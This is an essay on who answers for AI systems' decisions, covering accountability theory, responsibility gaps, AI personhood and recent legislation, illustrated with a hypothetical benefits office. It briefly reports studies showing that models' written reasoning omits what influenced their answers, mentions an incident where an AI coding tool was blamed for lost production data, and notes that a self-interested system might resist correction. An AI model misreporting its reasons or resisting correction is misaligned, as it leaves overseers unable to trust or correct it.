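# Keeping humans accountable for what AI systems do: why the system cannot answer for itself, and how to design oversight

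## What accountability means and why computers raise the question

Accountability for AI systems concerns who must explain a result, put it right and bear the consequences when a computer system has helped make a decision or has acted on someone's behalf. Governments use such systems to decide on taxes and social benefits, and judges in several US states consult them on sentencing and parole. When someone loses out, it is often unclear whom they should complain to.

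Discussions of the topic often start from a page of training material that IBM supposedly produced in 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The attribution to IBM rests on one image and one person's word. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter user, @bumblebike, who posted it in February 2017; a blog post, *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023), gives the day as the 17th. The page had turned up among the work papers of somebody's father, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the company's collection several times and could not find another copy, but that is weak evidence of a hoax, since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

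The maxim claims that nobody can hold a computer accountable, and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, roughly that only something that can itself be held accountable may make management decisions. A weaker premise is that someone must be accountable for every management decision. Under that premise, a computer may make such decisions as long as a person or an organisation answers for them. An anonymous blog post, *On the Paradox of Computational Accountability*, rewords the maxim in this spirit: "therefore all computer decisions are management decisions".

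Ordinary government gives the weaker premise some support, since a minister answers to parliament for decisions that civil servants made and the minister never saw. A defender of the original sentence can fairly reply that the civil servant still answers to the minister, whereas a computer cannot answer to anyone. How much this matters depends on whether the people responsible for the computer know enough about what it does, and can do enough about it, to answer for it properly.

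### A benefits office and some terms

A hypothetical benefits office has bought an AI tool that checks claimants' records and recommends stopping 500 payments a month. The tool is right in 400 of these cases, because the claimant is no longer entitled to the money, and wrong in the other 100. An officer must approve each recommendation before the payment stops, but is not told which ones are wrong. If the officer approves everything, 100 people a month lose money that the office owes them, and if the officer rejects everything, the office keeps making 400 payments that it should have stopped.

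Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the company that built the tool is its provider and the office is its deployer. The Act's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An office that built its own tool and put it into service under its own name would be both. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed other parts of Article 3 but not these two definitions.

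The officer is the reviewer, the person whose job is to check the system's output and approve it, override it or stop the system. (Legal texts often say "overseer".) The office has a human in the loop because no payment stops until the officer acts. "Human in the loop" means only that a person must take part before the output takes effect, regardless of how carefully that person checks it.

So far the tool only recommends. If the office also let it write to claimants, request documents and suspend payments, it would be an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out several steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as email, code or payments. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, connect the emergence of such systems with large language models with access to tools and services. Writers on accountability also use "agent" in an older sense, for a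 party who acts for someone else and has to answer to them, and a system does not meet that definition merely because it is called an AI agent.

### Five senses of "responsible"

The blog post that dates the IBM page describes the image using the word "responsible", where the page uses "accountable". The two are easy to confuse because everyday English barely separates them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed how much "responsible" covers with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson quotes in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. Courts found him responsible in criminal and civil proceedings, and he is morally responsible for many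 deaths.

When AI is involved, it helps to distinguish five relations. The most basic is causing a harm. A driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the crash, though nobody would blame her. Storms and software can also cause harm. A role duty comes with a post and exists before anything goes wrong, like a captain's duty to keep passengers safe. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame, which usually requires control over the act and knowledge of what one is doing. A bank's night guard who forgets to check a door, and so lets a burglar in, is morally responsible. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. It can exist without moral fault, as when a manufacturer owes damages for a defective product despite having done everything possible to make it safe. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to others who can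 judge it and impose consequences. A minister can be accountable to parliament without having caused any harm or being to blame.

These relations overlap, but one does not guarantee the others. Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary, but not sufficient, for moral responsibility and for liability. Johnson, however, writes that strict liability can fall on someone with no causal connection to the event. Her example is a manufacturer whose product did the damage, so it supports only the narrower claim that liability can exist without fault. Vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong, fits her claim better.

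In the benefits office, the tool is among the causes of every wrongly stopped payment. The officer has a duty to check, and the office may have to pay the money back. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what each person knew and could have done. Blame may seem due even though no one deserves it, which Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, and other philosophers call a responsibility gap. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but has no duties, liability or moral responsibility.

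### Accountability as a relation

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a single person, such as a superior, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

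Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is just supplying information. He avoids the word "sanction", though, since ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone and still win redress for people. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI but states flatly that there is no accountability without sanction. His historical model is clause 61 of Magna Carta, which had the barons elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of the twenty-five could take a complaint to the king and demand immediate redress, backed by the threat of force.

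By this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. The benefits office could publish its tool's error rate every month without anyone having to answer questions about it.

To describe an actual arrangement one has to say who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard and with what possible consequence. The standard is easy to leave out. Bovens mentions it when he observes that different forums apply different criteria, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* makes it explicit, quoting the political scientist Olsen, who counts the setting and applying of standards as part of accountability. For the invented benefits office the parts might look like this:

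| To whom | Who answers | For what | By what standard | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court | The office, as a legal body | Stopping one claimant's payment | Benefits law | Reversal of the decision, compensation |
| The national audit office | The head of the office | The tool's cost and results | Rules on public money, efficiency | A critical report that parliament can take up |
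| Parliament | The minister | The policy of using the tool | Political judgement | Calls for resignation |
| The officer's manager | The officer | Checks on individual cases | The office's instructions | Disciplinary measures |

Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, and the forums can reach different verdicts on the same facts. If stopping 400 payments saves far more than it costs to correct 100 mistakes, an auditor interested in efficiency may be satisfied, while a court would find each of the 100 mistaken decisions unlawful. None of the four rows lists the claimants as a forum, so they get an explanation only if a court or some other body demands one for them. Bovens is cautious about arrangements in which agencies account directly to their clients, because such arrangements often include no power to judge or sanction.

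The definition also helps with an objection to the first half of the IBM sentence. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, points out that companies can monitor a computer constantly, reprogram it as soon as it misbehaves, and replace it, and that nobody may treat a person this way. He takes the sentence to mean only that a computer cannot suffer social punishment, which he considers a clumsy way to improve behaviour. Kun largely agrees with him about the purpose of sanctions. He regards reward and punishment as tools for steering future conduct, and the last stage in his scheme is an update to the AI.

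Masley, however, is describing what Bovens calls control, which is broader than accountability because one can have power over a thing's behaviour without the thing having to justify itself to anybody. Suppose the provider fixes the tool and wrong recommendations fall from 100 a month to 20 (again an illustrative figure). That is a real improvement, and more than a reprimand to an officer would probably have achieved. But last month's 100 claimants still need someone to explain the decision and restore the money, and somebody had to have a reason to fix the tool. In Masley's own account that somebody is the company, since part of his case is that the public can easily identify a large company, complain to it and cost it money. Similarly, Kun's title asks about AI, but in his working definition the forum puts its questions about the AI to "a responsible party".

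### Why computers make that party harder to find

Holding people accountable in large organisations was difficult before computers. Many people contribute to a policy, and an outsider can seldom tell who contributed what, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He thinks that, except in small bodies such as cabinets, holding any member answerable for the whole fits badly with modern ideas of guilt. Judging each person by their own contribution is the fairest approach, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

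Software makes it harder to hold someone accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the classic case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

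A similar but smaller dispute arose in April 2026, after the software company PocketOS lost its production data. Its chief executive, Jer Crane, published a timeline blaming Cursor (an AI coding tool), Claude (an AI model) and Railway (a hosting service). In *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, the blogger genxjamerican (2026) agreed that all three were to blame but objected that Crane had left himself out. Because Claude is a model, the party that could answer for its part is Anthropic, the company that makes it.

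Distance and opacity also make it harder to hold people accountable. The designers of an automated system determine how it will make decisions, sometimes years before it affects anyone, and rarely see the results. Its users see only a small part of what it computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites American judges who relied on risk scores without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was a trade secret.

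Automation also changes who has discretion. In several countries, computers now do much of the work of deciding on student loans, benefits and tax returns. Bovens and Zouridis argued in 2002 that responsibility for such decisions had passed from "street-level" officials to the "system-level" managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. In the benefits office, this would mean that the officer a claimant can reach has little say over how the tool picks its 500 cases, because that is decided by managers and experts who never meet claimants.

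Not all of this is inherent in the technology. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software licences in which a company claims ownership of a product but disclaims any responsibility for how it performs. Any large project involves many hands, but people can stop blaming the computer and can change the licence terms.

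*Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls on every organisation that deploys advanced AI to state publicly which named person or body owns the decision if a system goes ahead despite a serious warning and causes harm. It does not accept "the model" or "the organisation" as an answer. That is stricter than the first of Bovens's strategies, which lets a forum deal with the organisation as a whole. In a focus group of software architects reported in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), participants agreed that a human must always be accountable, but one predicted that people would not accept a single person answering for a huge system managed by AI. This participant thought that either the AI's supplier would have to pay for the damage or the organisation would have to employ enough staff to really oversee the system. The benefits office could immediately name the officer who approves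 the cases one by one, but that officer had no part in choosing the tool.

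## Whether an AI system can be responsible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers reject the idea of letting current computers answer for what they do. The idea might appeal if the officer had too little say over the tool to answer fairly for its mistakes. Some philosophers doubt that a computer understands what it is doing, and others see no point in punishing it. There is also a legal worry about what owners would do if they could pass the blame to their software. These objections are best taken separately, because a system that could never deserve blame might still be able to own money and pay compensation out of it.

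### Grasping moral reasons

The capacity argument is about moral responsibility:

1. Only something that can grasp moral reasons and act on them can be morally responsible.
2. AI systems cannot grasp moral reasons or act on them.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be morally responsible.

Few people dispute that moral responsibility requires a grasp of moral reasons, which is why nobody blames a storm or a baby. Showing that AI systems lack this grasp is harder, and critics disagree about what is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions. Stahl argued in 2006 that computers do not understand the information they process, because understanding a moral statement means sharing in the form of life that gives it meaning. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's autonomy is undermined because engineers and programmers gave it its capacities. Véliz calls computers "moral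 zombies" because they may act like moral agents but lack sentience.

Hakli and Mäkelä's objection may also rule out human responsibility, since nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. They could reply that a provider sets a system's dispositions on purpose and can change them overnight, which no parent can do. Stahl wrote long before there were language models that can discuss at length why it is wrong to stop a disabled claimant's money without warning. Their fluency does not refute him, because he never denied that computers could produce fluent text. But if no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding, it is unclear how anyone could test his claim.

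*Between Hammer and Terminator* (Sileno and Zurek, 2023) breaks moral agency into parts that an engineer could work on. A moral agent must control its actions, foresee their outcomes, and evaluate both by some moral standard. Sileno and Zurek think machines can do each of these to some extent. An improved benefits tool might stop a payment, predict that the claimant will miss the rent, and give that outcome a low score, but somebody else decided how to score it. Sileno and Zurek distinguish applying a moral standard from working out which standard to apply, and hold that a device reasons like a moral agent only if it does both. If designers choose the standard, they remain responsible for it.

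Dennett suggested a different threshold in 1997. He thought a computer could be morally responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and could reflect on its desires, and he used HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as his example. On any of these accounts, the capacity argument is strong when applied to a tool that compares records with rules. It is weaker when applied to a system that can criticise its own instructions, and it does not prove that machines could never be responsible.

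### Having something to lose

Sparrow argued in 2007 that computers cannot suffer and that it is therefore impossible to punish them. A slightly broader version of his argument runs:

1. It makes sense to hold something responsible only if one could punish it.
2. Nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer or lose anything it values.
3. AI systems cannot suffer and have nothing to lose.
4. Therefore it makes no sense to hold them responsible.

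Courts regularly fine companies, even though companies do not suffer either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists four purposes of sanctions: deterrence, satisfying people's wish for justice, taking a faulty system out of use, and reform. A system does not have to feel anything to be taken out of use or reformed. On deterrence, the paper draws on Salib and Goldstein, who argue that an AI system with property rights would have something to lose, so the threat of losing it could influence the system's behavior.

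Such threats could work only on a system that looks ahead, values what it owns and adjusts its behaviour. The benefits tool does none of this. If a court fined it, it would keep recommending the same 500 stops a month until an engineer changed it, and the fine would matter only to whoever had to pay. Sileno and Zurek note that reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards and penalties, imitates pleasure and pain in a very simplified way. But the provider usually decides what to reward.

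Copying is a more serious problem than the absence of pain. If a court ordered the deletion of a misbehaving AI agent, its owner could start an identical one under another name the same afternoon. Leibo and colleagues concede this and compare it to a phoenix company, a new firm set up by the people behind an old one to escape its debts. Punishment works on people partly because they cannot easily change their bodies and social ties. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) object to AI personhood partly because frontier systems resemble swarms. They argue that even if such systems were conscious, their consciousness would not be the right kind for personhood.

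Leibo and colleagues want to artificially recreate the friction that human life supplies. AI agents would have to register before doing business, and might have to put up a deposit that they would forfeit for violations. A permanent record would link each new agent to the one that created it, and agents from a sanctioned operator might start on probation. The companies that supply the underlying models would refuse service to unregistered or sanctioned agents. Leibo and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies can afford to train such models. But the scheme works only as long as those companies enforce it, so somebody must first be able to hold them accountable. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines could avoid the checks.

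### Explaining its own conduct

In 2025 the Albanian government claimed to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement, a step it presented as part of its fight against corruption. A parliament that asked such a minister why a contract went to one bidder would certainly get a fluent reply. The answering argument casts doubt on its value:

1. To be accountable, an actor must be able to explain its conduct, and the explanation must report what actually led to it.
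2. AI systems' explanations often leave out or misstate what led to their output.
3. Therefore a forum cannot hold an AI system accountable on the strength of its own explanations.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether the reasoning that two models write out before answering mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question once normally and once with a hint at an answer, then looked at the cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, it supported the new answer without mentioning the hint.

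Another Anthropic study from the same year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. It had presumably learned how people explain addition from its training text, and learned separately how to add.

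People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, and then praised its quality. Requiring perfect self-knowledge would therefore disqualify human officials too. Officials and models differ mostly in their circumstances. An official who gives false reasons risks their career, colleagues may remember the case, and a court can compare the official's testimony with other people's. A model has no reputation of its own to protect, and someone who asks it about last month's decision may be talking to a newer version that played no part in it.

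The evidence is also less damning than it looks, because the hints were artificial, providers have since replaced the models, and an explanation that omits one influence may be accurate about the rest. In a later experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether it detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, correctly identified the concept in about a fifth of the trials. This shows that the model has some access to its own states, but far too little for a court to rely on.

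People can often test the reasons a system gives. Suppose the benefits tool recommends stopping a payment and gives undeclared income as the reason. The office can run the case again without the income and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does not, the income made no difference on its own. This test can produce a better explanation than the tool's, but the office is then the one giving the explanation.

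### Giving owners a way out

The incentive argument is about liability, and its conclusion concerns what lawmakers should do:

1. A legal person (anything to which the law gives rights and duties of its own) pays its own debts, and the people behind it usually do not have to.
2. If AI systems were legal persons, owners could therefore give them risky work and very little money.
3. Victims would go without compensation, and owners would have less reason to be careful.
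4. Therefore the law should not make AI systems legal persons.

None of this depends on what goes on inside the system, so it would apply even to a conscious machine. Companies have a motive to shift responsibility to their AI systems, as Air Canada showed when it unsuccessfully blamed its chatbot for a wrong answer. The International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to manage the tin market, offers a precedent. It ran up large debts and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The creditors sued the member states, but the English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. Courts can sometimes look behind a legal person and make its owners pay, but they rarely do, and there might be no one behind an AI system that runs without human direction.

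Owners can already avoid liability through an ordinary company, but AI entities may be much better suited to this. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability. Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can spread one activity over many entities, each with little capital. A rule that every entity must hold some capital then becomes ineffective.

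Zucca also doubts that pooling the risk would work, since many entities run on the same model and one defect can affect them all at once. In an invented example, 200 AI entities each have a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of €1 million, so the expected total is €2 million a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer's reserve of €6 million is enough in more than 199 years out of 200. If one shared defect causes all the losses, the expected total is the same, but the insurer faces no losses in 99 years out of 100 and €200 million in the remaining one. Zucca concludes that the decisive incentive shifts to the model's developer, who under current rules bears only a small part of the harm that the model's defects cause.

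### Accountable but not responsible

In 2004, Floridi and Sanders proposed giving up the search for moral responsibility in machines but keeping accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count an artificial agent as a moral agent if, at a suitable level of description, it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts, even if it has no free will. They compare it to a dog, which can save a life or wreck a sofa, and which people correct without thinking it morally responsible. Likewise, they would modify or delete an artificial agent that behaves badly. They think one advantage is that people would no longer always have to find a human culprit. This has some merit, because a forum determined to find one might settle on the benefits officer.

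But the proposal depends on an unusual sense of "accountable". Training a dog is control in Bovens's sense, because the dog doesn't justify its behavior to anyone. Johnson replies that computers do nothing without the people who design, install and instruct them, and that calling a system a moral agent draws attention away from those people. The proposal also leaves open who has to deal with a malfunctioning agent and make amends for it. The benefits tool might not qualify as an agent, because a tool that applies fixed rules does not adapt.

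Dog law itself supports holding the owner responsible. Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain draw on medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* calls this a "canine agentic framework". Under it, New York City's business chatbot, which told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian. It is not very dangerous, and the city has to compensate anyone the chatbot harms. A system that helps decide which emergency patients are treated first is a pit bull and needs closer regulation, but its owner is still accountable for it.

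A more ambitious suggestion is that machines could have duties that come with a role. Sullins (2006) considers a robot a moral agent if nobody directly controls it while it works, it appears to act intentionally, and it fills a social role whose duties it seems to understand. His example is a robot that does everything a nurse does and understands its place in the health system. Porter and colleagues allow AI systems tasks but no duties. Both views let a hospital write down what the robot must do and later say that it failed, so they differ less for design purposes than they seem to. But a human nurse can also object to the rota, resign, or answer to a professional body. If the robot has only a list of tasks, whoever gave it the job has to answer for its failure.

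### The company analogy

The best reason to take machine responsibility seriously is that people already hold companies responsible, though a company has no mind or body. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, and that both could be responsible under certain conditions.

A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a committee of three officials may stop a payment only if the claimant earns too much and has received a warning. Anna believes both. Ben believes only that the claimant earns too much, and Carla only that the claimant received a warning. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the payment stops, although Ben and Carla each think it should continue. The decision seems to belong to the committee more than to any member. List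 has long argued from such cases that groups themselves can be agents, and if a committee can be an agent, an agent does not need a brain.

The analogy between a company and an AI system works better for making decisions than for answering for them. When a claimant complains to a company, somebody there reads the letter, looks up the file, decides whether the company was wrong and changes the procedure. Courts can seize the company's assets, and its directors can lose their positions and, for some offences, go to prison. A company can answer for its actions because it contains people who can answer and has property they do not want to lose. An AI system has no such people or property unless someone supplies them. List himself would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or if someone has arranged to take over the liability.

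Leibo and colleagues think society should supply some of this. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that society can assign separately, so an AI system could sign contracts and face sanctions without having the right to vote or being considered conscious. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself, and the court can sell it to pay the judgment if the owner does not appear. They also cite the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with, and suggest a digital version in which AI agents must have registered capital or insurance.

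Such a fund could pay compensation, which is worth a good deal to a victim who would otherwise get nothing, but its value depends on its size. If each wrongly stopped payment is €600 (an invented figure), the benefits tool's 100 mistakes cost claimants €60,000 a month. A fund of €50,000 would run out in the first month, after compensating 83 of them. The Roman fund also capped what the owner owed, so copying it would reproduce the problem that worries opponents of AI personhood. The ship is a better model in this respect because it is expensive and its owner usually wants it back, whereas a seized copy of a program is easy to replace. Leibo and colleagues would therefore have courts seize the agent's registration, which is its right to do business.

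Even a generous fund can only pay compensation, and an insurer that does not want to pay twice will ask the office or the provider to explain the mistake and correct it. Leibo and colleagues are most persuasive about systems with no such party. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Requiring every system to have a human sponsor would not help if the sponsor is gone or has hidden behind shell companies. But someone sells that agent its computing power and could cut it off, and nearly all organisations that wonder who should answer for their AI deployed it themselves, still exist and can be identified.

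### Where the law stands

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status for robots, under which the most sophisticated ones might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, and a group of experts in AI and other fields objected to it in an open letter. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

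English law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of lawyers, infers from this in its statement on liability that an AI system cannot itself be legally responsible for harm, though people and businesses that use it can be. Even if AI systems were legal persons, a court would still need a standard of care, and it is not obvious whether to compare a diagnostic system with a reasonable doctor when the system is better than doctors at some things and worse at others.

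Several American states have gone further and forbidden AI personhood in advance. According to Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Idaho did so first, in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars any government body from granting or recognising it. Both laws also cover animals and the natural environment, and the Idaho sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts North Dakota as another such state, but Liebman shows that its legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person". Tennessee joined in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence from the definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

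Sponsors of the newer bills talk more about accountability. In Oklahoma, Representative Maynard said his bill would keep anyone from using AI to "avoid accountability" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). The House passed it 94 to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) indicates that it had not become law by June. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

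These laws prevent a company from naming its software as the party that owes damages, but they do not determine which person or company owes them instead. The Regulatory Review criticizes the laws for lacking an expiry date or a procedure for reconsidering them if the science changes. A legislature could add both without weakening the ban today. There may also be a loophole, because a company operated by an AI system is already a legal person, whatever the status of the software. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal personality of such companies.

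Argentina may be moving the other way. The Slovak blogger Lopušek writes in *Neľudská osoba* that President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents would run and which would not need human shareholders. He adds that the bill still requires a human administrator and leaves directors liable. If this second-hand account is right, even the most radical proposal so far keeps a person whom courts can summon.

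### What would change the verdicts

The capacity argument would be much weaker against a system that noticed morally relevant facts in unfamiliar cases, gave them similar weight however the user phrased the question, and could object to its own instructions for reasons that held up when challenged. A benefits tool like this might refuse to stop a payment to a claimant in hospital because the rule was plainly not meant for that case. This would not convince anyone who thinks moral agency requires sentience, and behaviour alone may never show whether a system is sentient.

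Sanctions would make sense for a system with a lasting identity that nobody could secretly copy or reset, and with money or permissions that it acted to keep. Engineers could probably build such a system, but it is not obvious that they should. A system that works to protect its own assets might also resist correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Bryson, who sees no good reason to create machines that compete with people for moral standing.

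To answer for its decisions, an AI system would need to give explanations that predict its behaviour. For example, if it gives undeclared income as its reason for a recommendation, removing that income from the case should reverse the recommendation. This should hold across thousands of cases, including ones where the true reason is embarrassing to the provider. The system would also need a reliable record of what it did in each case.

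The incentive argument depends on who pays when the money runs out, so improving the system would not answer it. Lawmakers could answer it by requiring enough capital or insurance to cover a defect that affects every copy at once, and by making the owner and the model's developer liable for any shortfall. But people and companies would then already be answering for the system, and its legal personality would matter mainly when nobody could find an owner.

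## Whether people remain responsible for what they could not predict

If an AI system cannot answer for its mistakes, the people around it have to, including some who did not foresee them. Suppose the benefits tool confuses a claimant called Marta with an employed woman of the same name and recommends stopping the claimant's payment. The officer sees earnings on the screen and approves. The provider had tested the tool without finding this fault, and the head of the office had read the test results before buying it. None of them obviously deserves blame.

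### Control and prediction

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that when machines learn, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. His argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. People control a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can predict what it will do.
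4. Therefore it is not fair to hold any of them responsible.

The second premise comes from the way responsibility normally passes from manufacturer to user. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and whoever switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

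Nobody can write a manual that specifies how a machine will behave if the machine changes its own rules. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its settings since the manufacturer installed it. Its error is also not an ordinary defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

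The benefits tool applies fixed rules, so an engineer could in principle have worked out in advance what would happen to Marta. Matthias's argument fits systems that keep learning while in use. It applies less well to a neural network that stays the same after training, though he points out that people can only find out what such a network has learned by testing it. He also treats moral and legal responsibility mostly together, but his argument is much weaker for legal liability, which can exist without control.

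The main weakness of Matthias's argument is that it does not specify what people have to predict. The head of the office cannot know that Marta will lose her money, but can know from earlier months that about 100 people will. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote because a statistic does not guarantee that the machine will make no errors. That is hard to accept, because someone who speeds through a village is to blame if they hit a person, even though they did not know whom they would hit or whether they would hit anyone. Matthias allows in other footnotes that a manufacturer may be responsible for failing to warn about dangers, and that society may knowingly choose a risky technology for its benefits. Both remarks suggest that people can be responsible for using a machine even if they could not foresee a particular error.

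### Four gaps and the wish to punish

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias describes only one of four gaps, and that large bureaucracies can produce such gaps without learning machines. The gap he describes is the culpability gap, in which someone is wronged and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The officer relied on a plausible record, the provider on its tests, and the head of the office on the provider. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always excuse themselves will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated.

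The moral accountability gap concerns the explanations people give one another. When Marta asks the officer why he stopped her money, he can say only that the tool recommended it. A doctor who cannot explain a computer's diagnosis to a patient is in the same position. People in this position also find it harder to reflect on their own actions.

The public accountability gap concerns what public bodies owe to citizens and their representatives. If a parliamentary committee asks how the tool matches names, the office may have to refer the committee to the provider, which may regard the method as a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of the systems they ran for welfare programmes in some American states.

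The active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong, when people who build or use a system do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm to others, or realise it but lack the training or motivation to act on it. Perhaps the provider's engineers thought of name matching as a purely technical matter, and nobody asked how many claimants share a name.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A tool that showed the two women's records side by side would help the officer explain the mistake to Marta, but would not make anyone more to blame. Disciplining a careless engineer would address culpability but still leave Marta without an explanation.

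In 2016, Danaher described another gap, the "retribution gap". People want to punish someone for a serious harm, but the machine is not a suitable target and no human deserves the punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite him on the danger that people will look for a scapegoat. If Marta lost her home because of the mistake, the newspapers would want someone to blame, and the officer's name is on the approval. He could become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

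### Replies to Matthias

Whether a responsibility gap exists depends partly on how it is defined. Da Silva measures the gap against people's intuitions about how much responsibility is due, so one can close it by finding more responsibility or by deciding that the intuitions are wrong. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older one. Some philosophers think that a person's control and knowledge settle whether they are responsible, and that blame should follow those facts. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think that the practice of holding people responsible comes first. Oimann and Tollon found no author in this second group who believed that the gap exists.

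One reply is that people meet Matthias's conditions when they choose to use a system they know to be unreliable. This works well for the 100 mistakes the office expects every month. But being responsible for a choice is different from being to blame for it. If stopping 400 unjustified payments was important enough, and no affordable procedure would have made fewer mistakes, the head of the office may have chosen correctly, which would still leave Marta with nobody to blame. The reply also does not cover a kind of fault that nobody had reason to suspect.

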